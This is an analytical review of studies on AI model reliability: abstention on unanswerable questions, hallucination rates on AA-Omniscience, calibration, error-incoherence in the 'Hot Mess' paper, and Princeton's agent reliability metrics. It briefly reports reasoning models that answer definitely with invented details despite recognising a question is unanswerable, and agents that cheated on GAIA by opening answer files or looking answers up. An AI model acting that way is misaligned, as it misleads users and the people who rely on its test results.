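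This is a forecast of sorts, but only a lower limit, and it covers only pretrained models. By contrast, a system that looked up answers in a fixed list, did sums on a calculator and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate. How many of a pretrained model's errors reach users depends on what developers do after pretraining.

### Questions that nobody could answer

SimpleQA's questions all have answers. Many real requests do not, such as how much of a drug to give a dog when the prescription is per kilogram and the owner has not given its weight. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, mixed with answerable ones. The unanswerable questions fall into six groups:

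- nobody knows the answer
- the question assumes something false
- the answer may have changed since the model's training
- the answer depends on personal views
- the background lacks a necessary detail
- the user's intention is unclear

For three of the datasets, Kirichenko and colleagues took problems from standard mathematics and science benchmarks and deleted everything before the final question.

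The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. A model that declined every question would have perfect recall, so the researchers also measured how often abstentions were justified, and they usually were. Another language model graded the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

Average recall barely changed between the smallest Llama 3.1 model, with 8 billion parameters, and the largest, with 405 billion. If the marker was equally likely to err in either direction, its mistakes would shrink a real difference by about a quarter, which is not enough to hide a large one. More accurate models were better at abstaining on the incomplete school mathematics problems but worse on questions whose answers had changed since training.

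Training had a clearer effect on abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models fine-tuned for reasoning, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, with the instruction-following models they were built from. The reasoning models' abstention recall was 24% lower on average, and it was lower even in mathematics and science, where they were more accurate. Giving s1.1 more reasoning tokens raised its accuracy, but its recall stayed flat on one mathematics dataset and fell on another. Results were mixed for o1, the only proprietary reasoning model tested.

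Tülu 3's makers published a checkpoint after each stage of post-training, so the stages can be compared. Fine-tuning on example answers and then on human preferences improved recall in most of the six groups, though not for questions with missing background. The last stage, reinforcement learning that rewards verifiably correct answers, reduced recall. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that this reward pushes models towards definite answers, which would follow from the break-even rule if abstaining earned nothing.

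The reasoning models often identified the problem in their written reasoning, which expressed more uncertainty than their final answers. Those answers were still definite and sometimes relied on details the model had made up. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models can internally recognize whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. A system prompt describing when to abstain raised recall in both kinds of model without causing many more unjustified abstentions.

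OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that o1-preview and o1-mini declined more SimpleQA questions than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and suggests that reasoning may help a model recognise when it lacks the answer. These models are old now, and the finding does not carry over to every kind of question. On AbstentionBench, GPT-4o did better than o1 on average. Recognising a missing fact and spotting a faulty question are evidently different skills. A reasoning model may also abstain on almost nothing in a purely factual test, as o4-mini did with an abstention rate of 1%.

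### AA-Omniscience and its 2026 results

The most current figures come from Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its test of factual knowledge, which launched with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Models get no tools, and the prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The net score is

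100·(c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

where c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and abstaining replies. A wrong answer costs one point, so the break-even confidence is 50%, although the prompt does not give the penalty. Abstaining on everything would score zero, which at launch would have placed a model fourth out of 36.

The hallucination rate here is i/(p + i + a), so partially correct answers count among the replies a model did not get right. Version 1.1, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores. The first five rows below use the original questions and the last two use version 1.1:

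| Model | Accuracy | Error rate | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% | −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 64% | about 0 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 49% | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 40% | 88% | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | 22% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 59% | 5% | 11% | 54 |

The figures for the first four models come from Jackson and colleagues, those for Gemini 3 Pro from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* and *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, and those for the last two from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Some entries are calculated from the published figures. For example, the error rate is accuracy minus the net score.

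Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model on version 1.1, about nine points above Gemini 4 Carbon, but gave nearly five times as many wrong answers. It is the better choice only if a wrong answer does the user less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. In the SimpleQA comparison, the more accurate model also gave more wrong answers, but here the two models are leading ones from rival companies, and the ratio between their error rates is larger.

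A model can have a very high hallucination rate but a much lower error rate. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* gives Gemini 3 Flash's hallucination rate as 91%, and Artificial Analysis recorded its accuracy as 54% early in 2026. Together, these figures imply that it was wrong on about 42% of all questions.

The hallucination rate can also rise without any new errors. Of every 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gets 68 right and 22 wrong, and abstains or answers partially on 10. If it learned the right answers to five of those 10, its accuracy would rise to 73% and its error rate would stay at 22%, but its hallucination rate would rise from 69% to 81%, because the 22 errors would be divided by the 27 questions it didn't get right instead of 32. A forecaster who wants to know whether a model is becoming safer to rely on should therefore track the error and abstention rates separately.

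According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, version 5.0 of the firm's Intelligence Index gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to one minus the hallucination rate. This rewards abstention in a widely quoted ranking, much as Kalai and colleagues recommend. But in the example just given, the five extra right answers would add 0.50 points to the index and the higher hallucination rate would subtract 0.64, so Fable 5.1 would score 0.14 points lower despite answering more questions correctly.

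Developers' own figures are harder to use. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its announcement first listed hallucination rates of 4.2% for the new model and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Within hours, OpenAI changed the figures to 2% and 9.4%, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), and it went on changing them. The company said its fixes were meant to give the best estimate of the available models' performance. The first pair implies that the hallucination rate fell by a factor of 2.9 between the two models, and the second implies a factor of 4.7. Anyone fitting a trend to these figures would need to know which test and which definition produced them, and neither pair is comparable with the rates on AA-Omniscience.

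### Size or training incentives

Among models with published parameter counts, Jackson and colleagues examined whether larger ones decline more of the questions they would get wrong. Accuracy rose clearly with size, but hallucination rates did not consistently fall, and some small models, including one with 9 billion parameters, had better net scores than larger ones. Consistent with this, Llama's results on AbstentionBench were flat across model sizes, and in the older model families avoidance declined with size.

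The blog post *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx, 2026) goes further and argues that very large models trained on a great deal of factual text learn to always give an answer. Its main evidence is that DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, had a hallucination rate of 94% on AA-Omniscience in June 2026, while GLM-5.2, with 753 billion, had 28%. Two models from different companies differ in much more than size, so this comparison shows little more than that size alone doesn't determine the rate. A low rate is also not much of an achievement by itself, because a model that can answer few questions correctly can reach one by declining nearly all the others. OpenAI gives the example of a question in Māori, which a model with no Māori can decline, while a model with a little has to estimate whether it can answer correctly.

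The better evidence holds size fixed and changes something else. The Tülu checkpoints and the reasoning models on AbstentionBench do this for training. Okutomi (2026), in *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, does it for instructions, by giving gpt-4.1-mini the same 532 yes-or-no factual questions under different policies. One policy forced an answer, and another let the model abstain when a question was too vague to answer responsibly:

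| | Forced to answer | Allowed to abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 100% | 43% |
| Right, of all questions | 64% | 32% |
| Wrong, of all questions | 36% | 11% |
| Wrong with confidence above 80% | 21% | 3% |

Changing the wording of the prompt, without changing the model, cut confident errors to about an eighth but also removed half the right answers. For every hundred questions, abstaining removed 32 right answers and 25 wrong ones. It therefore improves the score only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 1.3 times the credit for a right one, a break-even confidence of 56%. At AA-Omniscience's penalty of one point, the model would have scored better by answering every question.

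Abstention depends on training and instructions far more than on size. This supports part of the incentive argument but does not prove that benchmark scores are the incentive responsible. Google's models offer a rough test. Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88% when AA-Omniscience was new. Artificial Analysis then added the benchmark to its main index, and less than a year later Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11%. The timing is consistent with an effect of benchmark scores, but much else about the models changed too, and the questions are not quite the same. A stronger test would be to train the same model with and without a reward for abstaining and compare the two versions at equal accuracy.

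Gemini's error rate dropped from 40% to 5%, which a forecaster could not have predicted from the trend in either accuracy or earlier hallucination rates. Accuracy went from 54% to 59%, on questions that had become harder. In Artificial Analysis' listing from the spring of 2026, the lowest hallucination rate was still 17%, for Grok 4.20, and GPT-5.5, the most accurate model at the time, had a rate of 86%, according to arrowtsx. A developer can choose to change this rate substantially in one release, in either direction.

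### Calibration before and after post-training

The evidence that scale helps was stronger in 2022, when *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al.) reported that, with the right prompt, a model can give a probability that its answer is correct, and that these probabilities become better calibrated as models grow. It was reasonable then to expect larger models to be better at abstaining when they would otherwise answer wrongly.

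Post-training has since weakened that expectation. Pretraining favours calibration because miscalibrated probabilities raise the loss. Reinforcement learning optimises a different objective, and rewarding only right answers does not keep the probabilities calibrated. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the pretrained model was well calibrated and became less so after reinforcement learning. A calibration trend fitted to pretrained models therefore may not hold for the models people use.

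Even good calibration would not guarantee abstention. A model can accurately estimate its chance of being right and still answer, as the reasoning models did on AbstentionBench, because declining is a separate behaviour that has to be rewarded in training or requested in the instructions.

Reported confidence also poorly predicted which subjects would benefit from abstention. Okutomi sorted the 532 questions into 11 subjects and measured how much each gained from a policy of self-criticism before answering. Uncertainty calculated from gpt-4.1-mini's stated confidence had a rank correlation of −0.07 with that gain, though the estimate is very imprecise with only 11 subjects. The error rate under forced answering, which can only be measured on questions with known answers, had a correlation of 0.85.

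## Consistency across repeated runs and model sizes

Operators need to know whether a model that gets something wrong would get it wrong again. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of models' error repeats from run to run, how much varies, and how these proportions change as models grow. The main question was whether very capable AI would fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically, but the measurements also apply to ordinary reliability.

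### Splitting error into bias and variance

Suppose a model answers the same question many times. Bias is the distance between its average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely the individual answers scatter around that average. The two add up to the total:

error = bias² + variance

For a multiple-choice question, the error can be the average Brier score, |y − f|², where f lists the probabilities the model gives the options in one run and y has 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. If f̄ is the average of f over all runs, bias² is |y − f̄|² and the variance is the average of |f − f̄|². Over a set of questions,

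error-incoherence = total variance / total error

A value of 0 means that the model makes the same mistakes every time, and 1 means that its average answer is right and all its error comes from scatter. Hägele and colleagues replaced the squared distances with a measure based on logarithms of probabilities, like the one used for loss, for their main multiple-choice results, but squared distances gave similar results.

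If a model passes a pass-or-fail test with probability p, bias² is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). They add up to the failure rate, 1 − p, and dividing the variance by this total gives an error-incoherence of p. Over many tests, error-incoherence is the chance that a rerun of a randomly chosen failure would pass. Of the two agents from earlier, Agent A succeeds on every task 90% of the time, and Agent B always solves the same 90% of tasks. Both have an error of 0.10, but error-incoherence is 90% for Agent A and 0% for Agent B.

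A good model can therefore have high error-incoherence. If Agent A's success rate rose from 90% to 99% on every task, it would fail a tenth as often and its pass^8 would rise from 43% to 92%, but its error-incoherence would also rise from 90% to 99%.

The same thing can happen when a developer trains a larger model. In this invented example, the third model repeats the improvement from the first to the second, with bias² falling sixfold and variance falling by half:

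| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias² | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.008 |
| Variance | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Error | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.033 |
| Error-incoherence | 25% | 50% | 75% |

From the small model to the medium one, error-incoherence doubles even though the variation between runs halves. Total error falls fourfold over the same step, from 0.40 to 0.10, so a forecast that assumes another fourfold fall would put the large model's error at 0.025. Its actual error is a third higher, because most of what remains is variance, which falls more slowly.

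### Trends by model size and difficulty

Hägele and colleagues tested three proprietary reasoning models (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini) and Alibaba's open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The main benchmarks were GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MMLU (general knowledge) and SWE-Bench (agents fixing reported problems in real software). They collected at least 30 samples per question or task. A check with 100 samples showed that averages over a whole benchmark stabilize after about 30 samples, though the figures for single questions may not.

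On GPQA and MMLU, the 30 samples came from three runs with each of ten different sets of example questions in the prompt. The variance therefore includes the effect of changing the examples as well as the randomness of sampling.

To study the effect of model size, they sorted the questions into equal groups by how long Qwen3 32B reasoned about them. Reasoning length is a reasonable proxy for difficulty, because accuracy was lower on questions with longer reasoning and models of different sizes tended to reason longest about the same questions. However, Qwen3 32B is also the largest model in the comparison. The hardest group consists of the questions it reasoned about longest, which may make its answers there look more variable than they would under an independent ranking.

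They then fitted separate trends for bias and variance against model size. If bias² falls in proportion to N^(−b) and variance in proportion to N^(−v), the ratio of variance to bias² changes as N^(b − v). Error-incoherence therefore rises with size when b is larger than v, even though bias and variance are both falling.

On MMLU, error fell with model size in every group. Bias fell at a similar rate on easy and hard questions, but variance fell much more slowly on hard ones. As a result, error-incoherence fell on the easy questions but stayed flat or rose on the hardest, where the trend was noisy. GPQA showed the same pattern.

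Results from other model families only partly match these findings. On the hardest MMLU questions, error-incoherence tended to rise with size for Google's Gemma 3 but not for Meta's Llama 3. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did, so a forecaster would learn more from how long a model reasons about the questions than from the size of the next model.

### Models trained to imitate an optimiser

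Hägele and colleagues found a clearer size trend in small models they trained themselves, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters. Each model learned to predict the next step of a simple optimiser from its current position. The optimiser is a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of four variables. They then let the models run on their own for 2,048 steps from 4,096 starting points and measured how far from the lowest point the models ended up.

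Single-step loss followed a power law in model size. In the full runs, bias fell much faster than variance as models grew, so error-incoherence rose. Hägele and colleagues conclude that larger models learn the correct goal sooner than they learn to reach it reliably.

The models always chose the most probable token, so a model started twice from the same point would take the same path both times. The variance is between different starting points, so a deployer learns little from it about whether an agent will handle the same request the same way twice.

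### Longer reasoning

The most consistent finding was that, on every benchmark, error-incoherence was higher when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Some of this reflects difficulty, since models think longer about hard questions. To control for that, Hägele and colleagues split the samples for each question at the median reasoning length. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half. Splitting SWE-Bench runs by number of actions gave a similar result.

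*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a different explanation. A long argument can justify more of the available answers than a short one, which may justify only one or two. If so, longer samples would vary more because of the questions, regardless of the model. The split at the median can't rule this out. The correlation is still useful to a deployer under either explanation, because an unusually long run suggests that another run might give a different answer.

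When the reasoning budget, a setting that controls how much a model reasons, was raised, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that larger budgets give models more chances to find and correct mistakes. The effect was much smaller than the difference between samples in which a model happened to reason briefly and those in which it happened to reason at length.

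### Ensembling as a remedy

Ensembling means running a model several times and combining the answers. If the runs are independent and the operator averages the probabilities from E of them, then

error = bias² + variance / E

Hägele and colleagues checked the formula with o4-mini on GPQA, using 320 samples per question and ensembles of up to 32. As predicted, variance fell in proportion to 1/E, where E is the ensemble size, and bias did not change.

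Error-incoherence is therefore the share of the error that averaging could remove. In the earlier example, averaging five runs would cut the small model's error by 20%, from 0.40 to 0.32, and the medium model's by 40%, from 0.10 to 0.06, because the medium model has twice the error-incoherence.

A majority vote discards the minority answers instead of averaging them in. If each run is right with probability 0.9, a vote of five runs is right 99% of the time. If each run is right with probability 0.4 and the wrong runs all agree, the vote is right only 32% of the time. Voting makes the model more consistent in both cases, but in the second case it also makes the model wrong more often.

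Both methods multiply the cost, and neither helps much once an agent has sent an email or deleted a file. Agents often cannot undo an action and try again, so they need single runs to be consistent. Researchers at Princeton have measured this consistency separately.

### Objections to the measure and the replies

RobertM (2026) objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the "Hot Mess" paper defined "incoherence" technically but drew conclusions that depend on the word's ordinary meaning. By the technical definition, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost entirely incoherent even though it would hardly ever be wrong, and a broken model that gave the same answer to everything would be perfectly coherent.

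RobertM also disputed the emphasis on larger models being more incoherent "in several settings". For Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly in the other. The rises for Qwen3 looked like noise.

In a reply about *The Hot Mess of AI*, one of the paper's authors said the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. The paper's final version uses "error-incoherence", but the abstract on the conference's page still says "incoherence". Another author, Sohl-Dickstein, apologised for parts of the accompanying blog post. The team revised the post, which now describes the relationship between model intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

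Sohl-Dickstein maintained that two of the three settings in which the paper compares models of different ability show a robust positive relationship between ability and incoherence. One of these is the imitation optimiser, and the other is a survey in which 11 people ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models, with some respondents ranking by intelligence and the rest by coherence. Neither provides much evidence about repeated runs of a language model. The third setting does, and there the two sides are close. Larger models are not reliably less error-incoherent on hard questions, and the evidence that they are more so is weak.

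They still disagree more about what this implies for very capable AI. Sohl-Dickstein expects measured trends in the parts of the error to predict future failures better than thought experiments do. RobertM sees no basis for extending trends from small models that far. David Johnston, who partly defended the paper in the comments, thought a well-calibrated description of it would be "extremely weak evidence" that such systems will be more prone to confusion than to scheming.

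Another commenter pointed out that the best strategy is sometimes random. A good poker player bluffs unpredictably, and the measure would count that as incoherence. This would be a serious problem for open-ended tasks, but GPQA and MMLU questions each have one right answer, and on SWE-Bench two different solutions count as the same if they pass the same tests.

*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that an agent may lose track of an early instruction, fail to look for information it needs, or weigh the situation wrongly, and that each failure calls for a different fix. The post suggests repeating the instruction just before the decision to see whether the failure disappears. It reports no results, but such a test could show which part of the variance better engineering would remove.

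### Consistency across paraphrases

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, July 2026) found that larger Qwen3 models answer more consistently when a question is reworded, which seems to contradict the results on hard questions. The finding extends Zhou and colleagues' findings on sensitivity to wording in older models.

One study tested 13 models on factual questions from SimpleQA and TruthfulQA and mathematics problems from GSM8K and MATH-500. GPT-4.1-mini wrote paraphrases of each question, and automatic checks discarded those that changed the meaning or stayed too close to the original. The models always chose the most probable token, so differences between answers came from the wording and not from random sampling.

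The mismatch rate is the share of questions on which the verdict for the original wording differs from the most common verdict across the paraphrases. Each verdict is right, wrong or, for factual questions, not attempted. On GSM8K, the mismatch rate fell from 17.7% for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 4.1% for the 32-billion-parameter one. It also fell overall on TruthfulQA and MATH-500. On SimpleQA, the smallest model had the lowest rate, 9%, but only because it declined about 90% of the questions.

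Accuracy alone would have hidden most of the inconsistency between wordings. Qwen3 1.7B got 16.9% of the TruthfulQA questions right in their original wording and 16.9% right by majority across the paraphrases. Whether the model was right changed on 23% of the questions, but the gains and losses cancelled out.

The two studies can both be right because they measure inconsistency against different totals. Faghih and colleagues count it as a share of all questions, while Hägele and colleagues count it as a share of the error. If inconsistency falls but errors fall proportionally faster, inconsistency becomes a smaller share of all questions but a larger share of the error.

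The GSM8K results allow a direct check. If a model gets a question right in a share p of its wordings, the chance that two randomly chosen wordings produce different verdicts is 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance. Faghih and colleagues report this chance, so half of it, divided by the average error, gives the error-incoherence across wordings. For Qwen3 models with reasoning turned off:

| Parameters | Average accuracy across wordings | Variance | Error-incoherence |
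|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 58.3% | 0.115 | 28% |
| 1.7 billion | 77.4% | 0.080 | 35% |
| 4 billion | 85.6% | 0.060 | 42% |
| 8 billion | 87.0% | 0.055 | 42% |
| 14 billion | 89.0% | 0.045 | 41% |
| 32 billion | 88.9% | 0.045 | 41% |

From the smallest model to the largest, variance fell by about 60% while error-incoherence rose from 28% to 41%, with the entire rise occurring by 4 billion parameters. With reasoning turned on, as in Hägele and colleagues' Qwen3 experiments, variance halved and error-incoherence stayed between 37% and 44%. So models can become more consistent as measured by variance without becoming more consistent as measured by error-incoherence.

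This result does not reproduce the finding that error-incoherence decreases on easy questions, although GSM8K is a fairly easy benchmark. The studies also differ in their source of variation and how they score answers. Faghih and colleagues describe their test as complementary to repeated sampling.

Faulty paraphrases probably account for some of the remaining variance. Human annotators agreed with the automatic checks on only 92% of the GSM8K pairs they examined. If 8% of paraphrases changed the question, and each question had about eight paraphrases, nearly half of the questions would have at least one faulty version. This would most affect the strictest measure, the share of questions a model gets right in every wording. For Qwen3 32B on GSM8K, that share was 68%, compared with 94% accuracy on the original wording, but faulty paraphrases may explain part of the gap. The trend in the mismatch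 rate is more robust. The rate still fell with model size, from 18.8% to 2.9%, when a second, stronger model checked the paraphrases.

Faghih and colleagues also tried having models paraphrase each question themselves before answering it. On a sample of SimpleQA, this raised accuracy for six of seven models, but often with a large increase in wrong answers. Qwen3 8B answered 1.3 percentage points more of the questions correctly and 28 points more incorrectly, because it attempted questions it had previously declined.

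Consistency across paraphrases improves with model size regularly enough that a forecast is worth testing. A power law fitted to the GSM8K mismatch rates of the five smaller Qwen3 models predicts 2.1% for the 32-billion-parameter model, about half the actual 4.1%. With the stricter check on paraphrases, the prediction is 1.7% and the actual rate is 2.9%. Both forecasts are too optimistic, like the one for Sato's multiplication errors, and again the largest model did no better than the next largest.

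## Princeton's measurements of agent reliability

When an AI agent repeats a task, its answer, actions, costs and any damage it causes can vary. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured all of these in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, using agents built on 15 models. They concluded that 24 months of rapid gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. Their figures support a slow rise in the overall reliability score, but several of their metrics depend more on accuracy than the researchers suggest.

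### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and ranged from Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) to Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026). The study used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions, each with one exact answer, that require browsing the web, reading files or running code. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service. The agent talks to a simulated customer and edits a database, and passes if the database ends up in the right state.

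Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. On Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy is 52.8% on all 50 tasks and 71.8% on the 26. Its predictability score, which depends on stated confidence, rises from 0.56 to 0.78, because a faulty answer key marks some confident, correct answers wrong and so makes the agent look overconfident. With only 26 tasks, the standard error at 80% accuracy could be as large as eight points.

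Each agent was to attempt every task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero where possible, so that the model always picks its most probable token. Any remaining variation then comes from sources such as rounding and server load. Reasoning models don't offer this setting, so they ran with their defaults, which may have made them look less consistent.

For some further runs, GPT-4o rewrote each task in five ways, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. In others, tools failed at random, or data came back in a different format, with renamed fields or 12-hour times. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

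### Twelve metrics and one overall score

Rabanser and colleagues took their four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better:

| Dimension | Metric | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed |
| Consistency | Trajectory, mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference between two runs in how often they use each type of action |
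| Consistency | Trajectory, order of actions | 1 minus the average share of steps that must change to turn one run's sequence into another's |
| Consistency | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the standard deviation of cost, time and so on, divided by the mean |
| Robustness | Faults, environment and prompts (three metrics) | Accuracy under the changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
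| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between confidence and accuracy |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Chance that a success has higher stated confidence than a failure |
| Predictability | Brier | 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks on which the agent broke no rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | 1 minus the average weight of the worst violation, over tasks with a violation |

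The harm weights are 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high, and GPT-4o did the judging.

The overall score is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The figures in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, show how each is calculated. Robustness is the average of its three metrics. Consistency is the average of outcome consistency, resource consistency and the mean of the two trajectory metrics. Predictability equals the Brier metric for all 15 agents, so calibration and discrimination affect it only through the Brier metric. Outcome consistency, the metric closest to pass^k, makes up only one ninth of the overall score.

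Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because averaging could hide rare disasters. They define risk as the chance of a violation times its average severity. An agent that did severe harm on one task in a hundred would have a risk of 0.01. If safety were a quarter of the overall score, that harm would lower the score by only 0.0025.

### The corrected consistency metric

The February 2026 preprint contained a mistake in its consistency metric. To separate consistency from accuracy, the metric divided the variance between a task's runs by p(1 − p), the maximum possible at success rate p. But the variance of pass-or-fail results is always p(1 − p), and the sample variance formula multiplies this by K/(K − 1), where K is the number of runs. With five runs, the ratio was therefore 1.25 for every task with mixed results. The metric, which is one minus this ratio, was −0.25,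 and the code raised it to 0. An agent that succeeded in four of five runs got the same 0 as one that succeeded in three.

Four readers pointed this out. The corrected version divides the variance by 0.25, the largest variance a pass-or-fail task can have. A task with success rate p therefore scores 1 − p(1 − p)/0.25, which simplifies to (2p − 1)². Four successes in five attempts now score 0.36, and three score 0.04. The new score changes smoothly with p, but it no longer adjusts for accuracy, which was the purpose of the original division.

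The score is also somewhat too high when there are few runs. A task that an agent passes half the time should score 0, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average, because chance often makes the split between passes and failures lopsided. Some of the published τ-bench accuracies, such as 82.1%, are impossible with five runs of 26 tasks but possible with three. With three runs, the same task would score 0.33 on average.

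The final version also closed three ways of cheating on GAIA. Agents could previously open a file containing the answer, tell from file paths which benchmark they were taking, or look up the answers on websites that host them. Scores from the preprint and the final version are therefore not comparable.

### Trends in each metric

According to Rabanser and colleagues, overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Google's models allow a closer look, because the study includes an older and a newer model in each of two product lines. The table shows averages over both benchmarks, with the change divided by the time between releases (11 months for Pro and 13 for Flash):

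| Measure | Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro | Per year | Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.62 → 0.79 | +0.19 | 0.53 → 0.80 | +0.25 |
| Overall reliability | 0.80 → 0.84 | +0.04 | 0.73 → 0.85 | +0.11 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.69 → 0.81 | +0.13 | 0.73 → 0.85 | +0.11 |
| Trajectory, mix | 0.86 → 0.82 | −0.04 | 0.82 → 0.79 | −0.03 |
| Trajectory, order | 0.72 → 0.68 | −0.04 | 0.67 → 0.63 | −0.04 |
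| Resource consistency | 0.71 → 0.79 | +0.09 | 0.70 → 0.74 | +0.04 |
| Calibration | 0.74 → 0.81 | +0.08 | 0.61 → 0.80 | +0.17 |
| Discrimination | 0.71 → 0.65 | −0.07 | 0.65 → 0.54 | −0.10 |
| Brier | 0.74 → 0.80 | +0.07 | 0.62 → 0.81 | +0.17 |
| Fault robustness | 0.97 → 0.98 | +0.01 | 0.88 → 1.00 | +0.11 |
| Environment robustness | 0.99 → 0.98 | −0.01 | 0.90 → 1.00 | +0.09 |
| Prompt robustness | 0.80 → 0.85 | +0.06 | 0.76 → 0.90 | +0.13 |
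| Compliance | 0.94 → 0.97 | +0.03 | 0.93 → 0.99 | +0.06 |
| Harm severity | 0.42 → 0.50 | +0.09 | 0.39 → 0.88 | +0.45 |

Each slope is calculated from only two models, so it shows the trend's direction and rough size but not whether the trend is linear. The large jump in harm severity means little, because that metric is an average over violations and the newer Flash model committed very few.

Accuracy rose about four times as fast as overall reliability for Pro and about twice as fast for Flash. But the two scales are hard to compare, because the least accurate of the 15 agents solved only 17% of tasks and still had a reliability score of 0.69, while the top score is 0.87. The difference is smaller if we compare the percentage drop in each measure's shortfall from 1, as on a log-error axis. On τ-bench, Flash's errors fell by 53% and its reliability shortfall fell by 50%, from 0.28 to 0.14.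 On GAIA, reliability still improved more slowly, with errors down 61% and the shortfall down 38%.

Princeton University reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. Its *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a consistency score of 0.61 on GAIA and 0.84 on the other benchmark.

Both Gemini lines became more consistent in their results but less consistent in how they reached them. All 15 agents varied more in the order of their actions than in the mix of actions they took. Such variation may not matter if the result is right, but it makes an agent harder to audit. It also changes what is left unfinished if the agent is interrupted. An agent that sometimes charges a card before checking the stock could leave a customer charged for an unavailable item.

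Calibration has clearly improved in recent models, most of all in Anthropic's, but the results for discrimination are mixed. Rabanser and colleagues found that discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but stagnated or declined on GAIA. The least accurate agent scored 0.73 for discrimination on GAIA but about 0.41 on τ-bench, which is worse than chance. The top-ranked agent scored 0.80 on GAIA and about 0.70 on τ-bench. The paper's printed formula gives no credit for ties, which may account for scores below 0.5. Google's models were an exception to the improvement on τ-bench, where discrimination fell from about 0.67 to 0.58 for Pro and stayed close to chance for Flash. So a model can get better at estimating how often it succeeds but worse at telling which tasks it has failed.

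Fault robustness is near its ceiling, with eight of the 15 agents averaging 1.00 and only three below 0.95. But the test was mild. The software injected a fault into 20% of calls, then retried up to three times with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. That should leave 10.5% of the faults (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), or about 2% of all calls. The models differed more when prompts were paraphrased, with prompt robustness ranging from 0.76 to 0.96. Most leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench when the wording changed, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that slightly misreading a GAIA task can lead an agent to run an entirely different web search.

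On safety, the newest models broke fewer rules. The most common violation was getting money wrong, such as an incorrect charge or refund.

### How far accuracy determines the scores

Rabanser and colleagues describe their four dimensions as independent of raw capability. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say more cautiously in *New Paper*, a post about the preprint, that they designed the metrics so that gains in accuracy would not automatically produce gains in reliability. Across the 15 agents on the dashboard, though, average accuracy and overall reliability correlate at 0.92. Agents with accuracy 10 points higher have reliability about 0.026 higher on average, and a line fitted to the data predicts most agents' reliability to within about 0.02. On GAIA alone, the correlation is 0.76.

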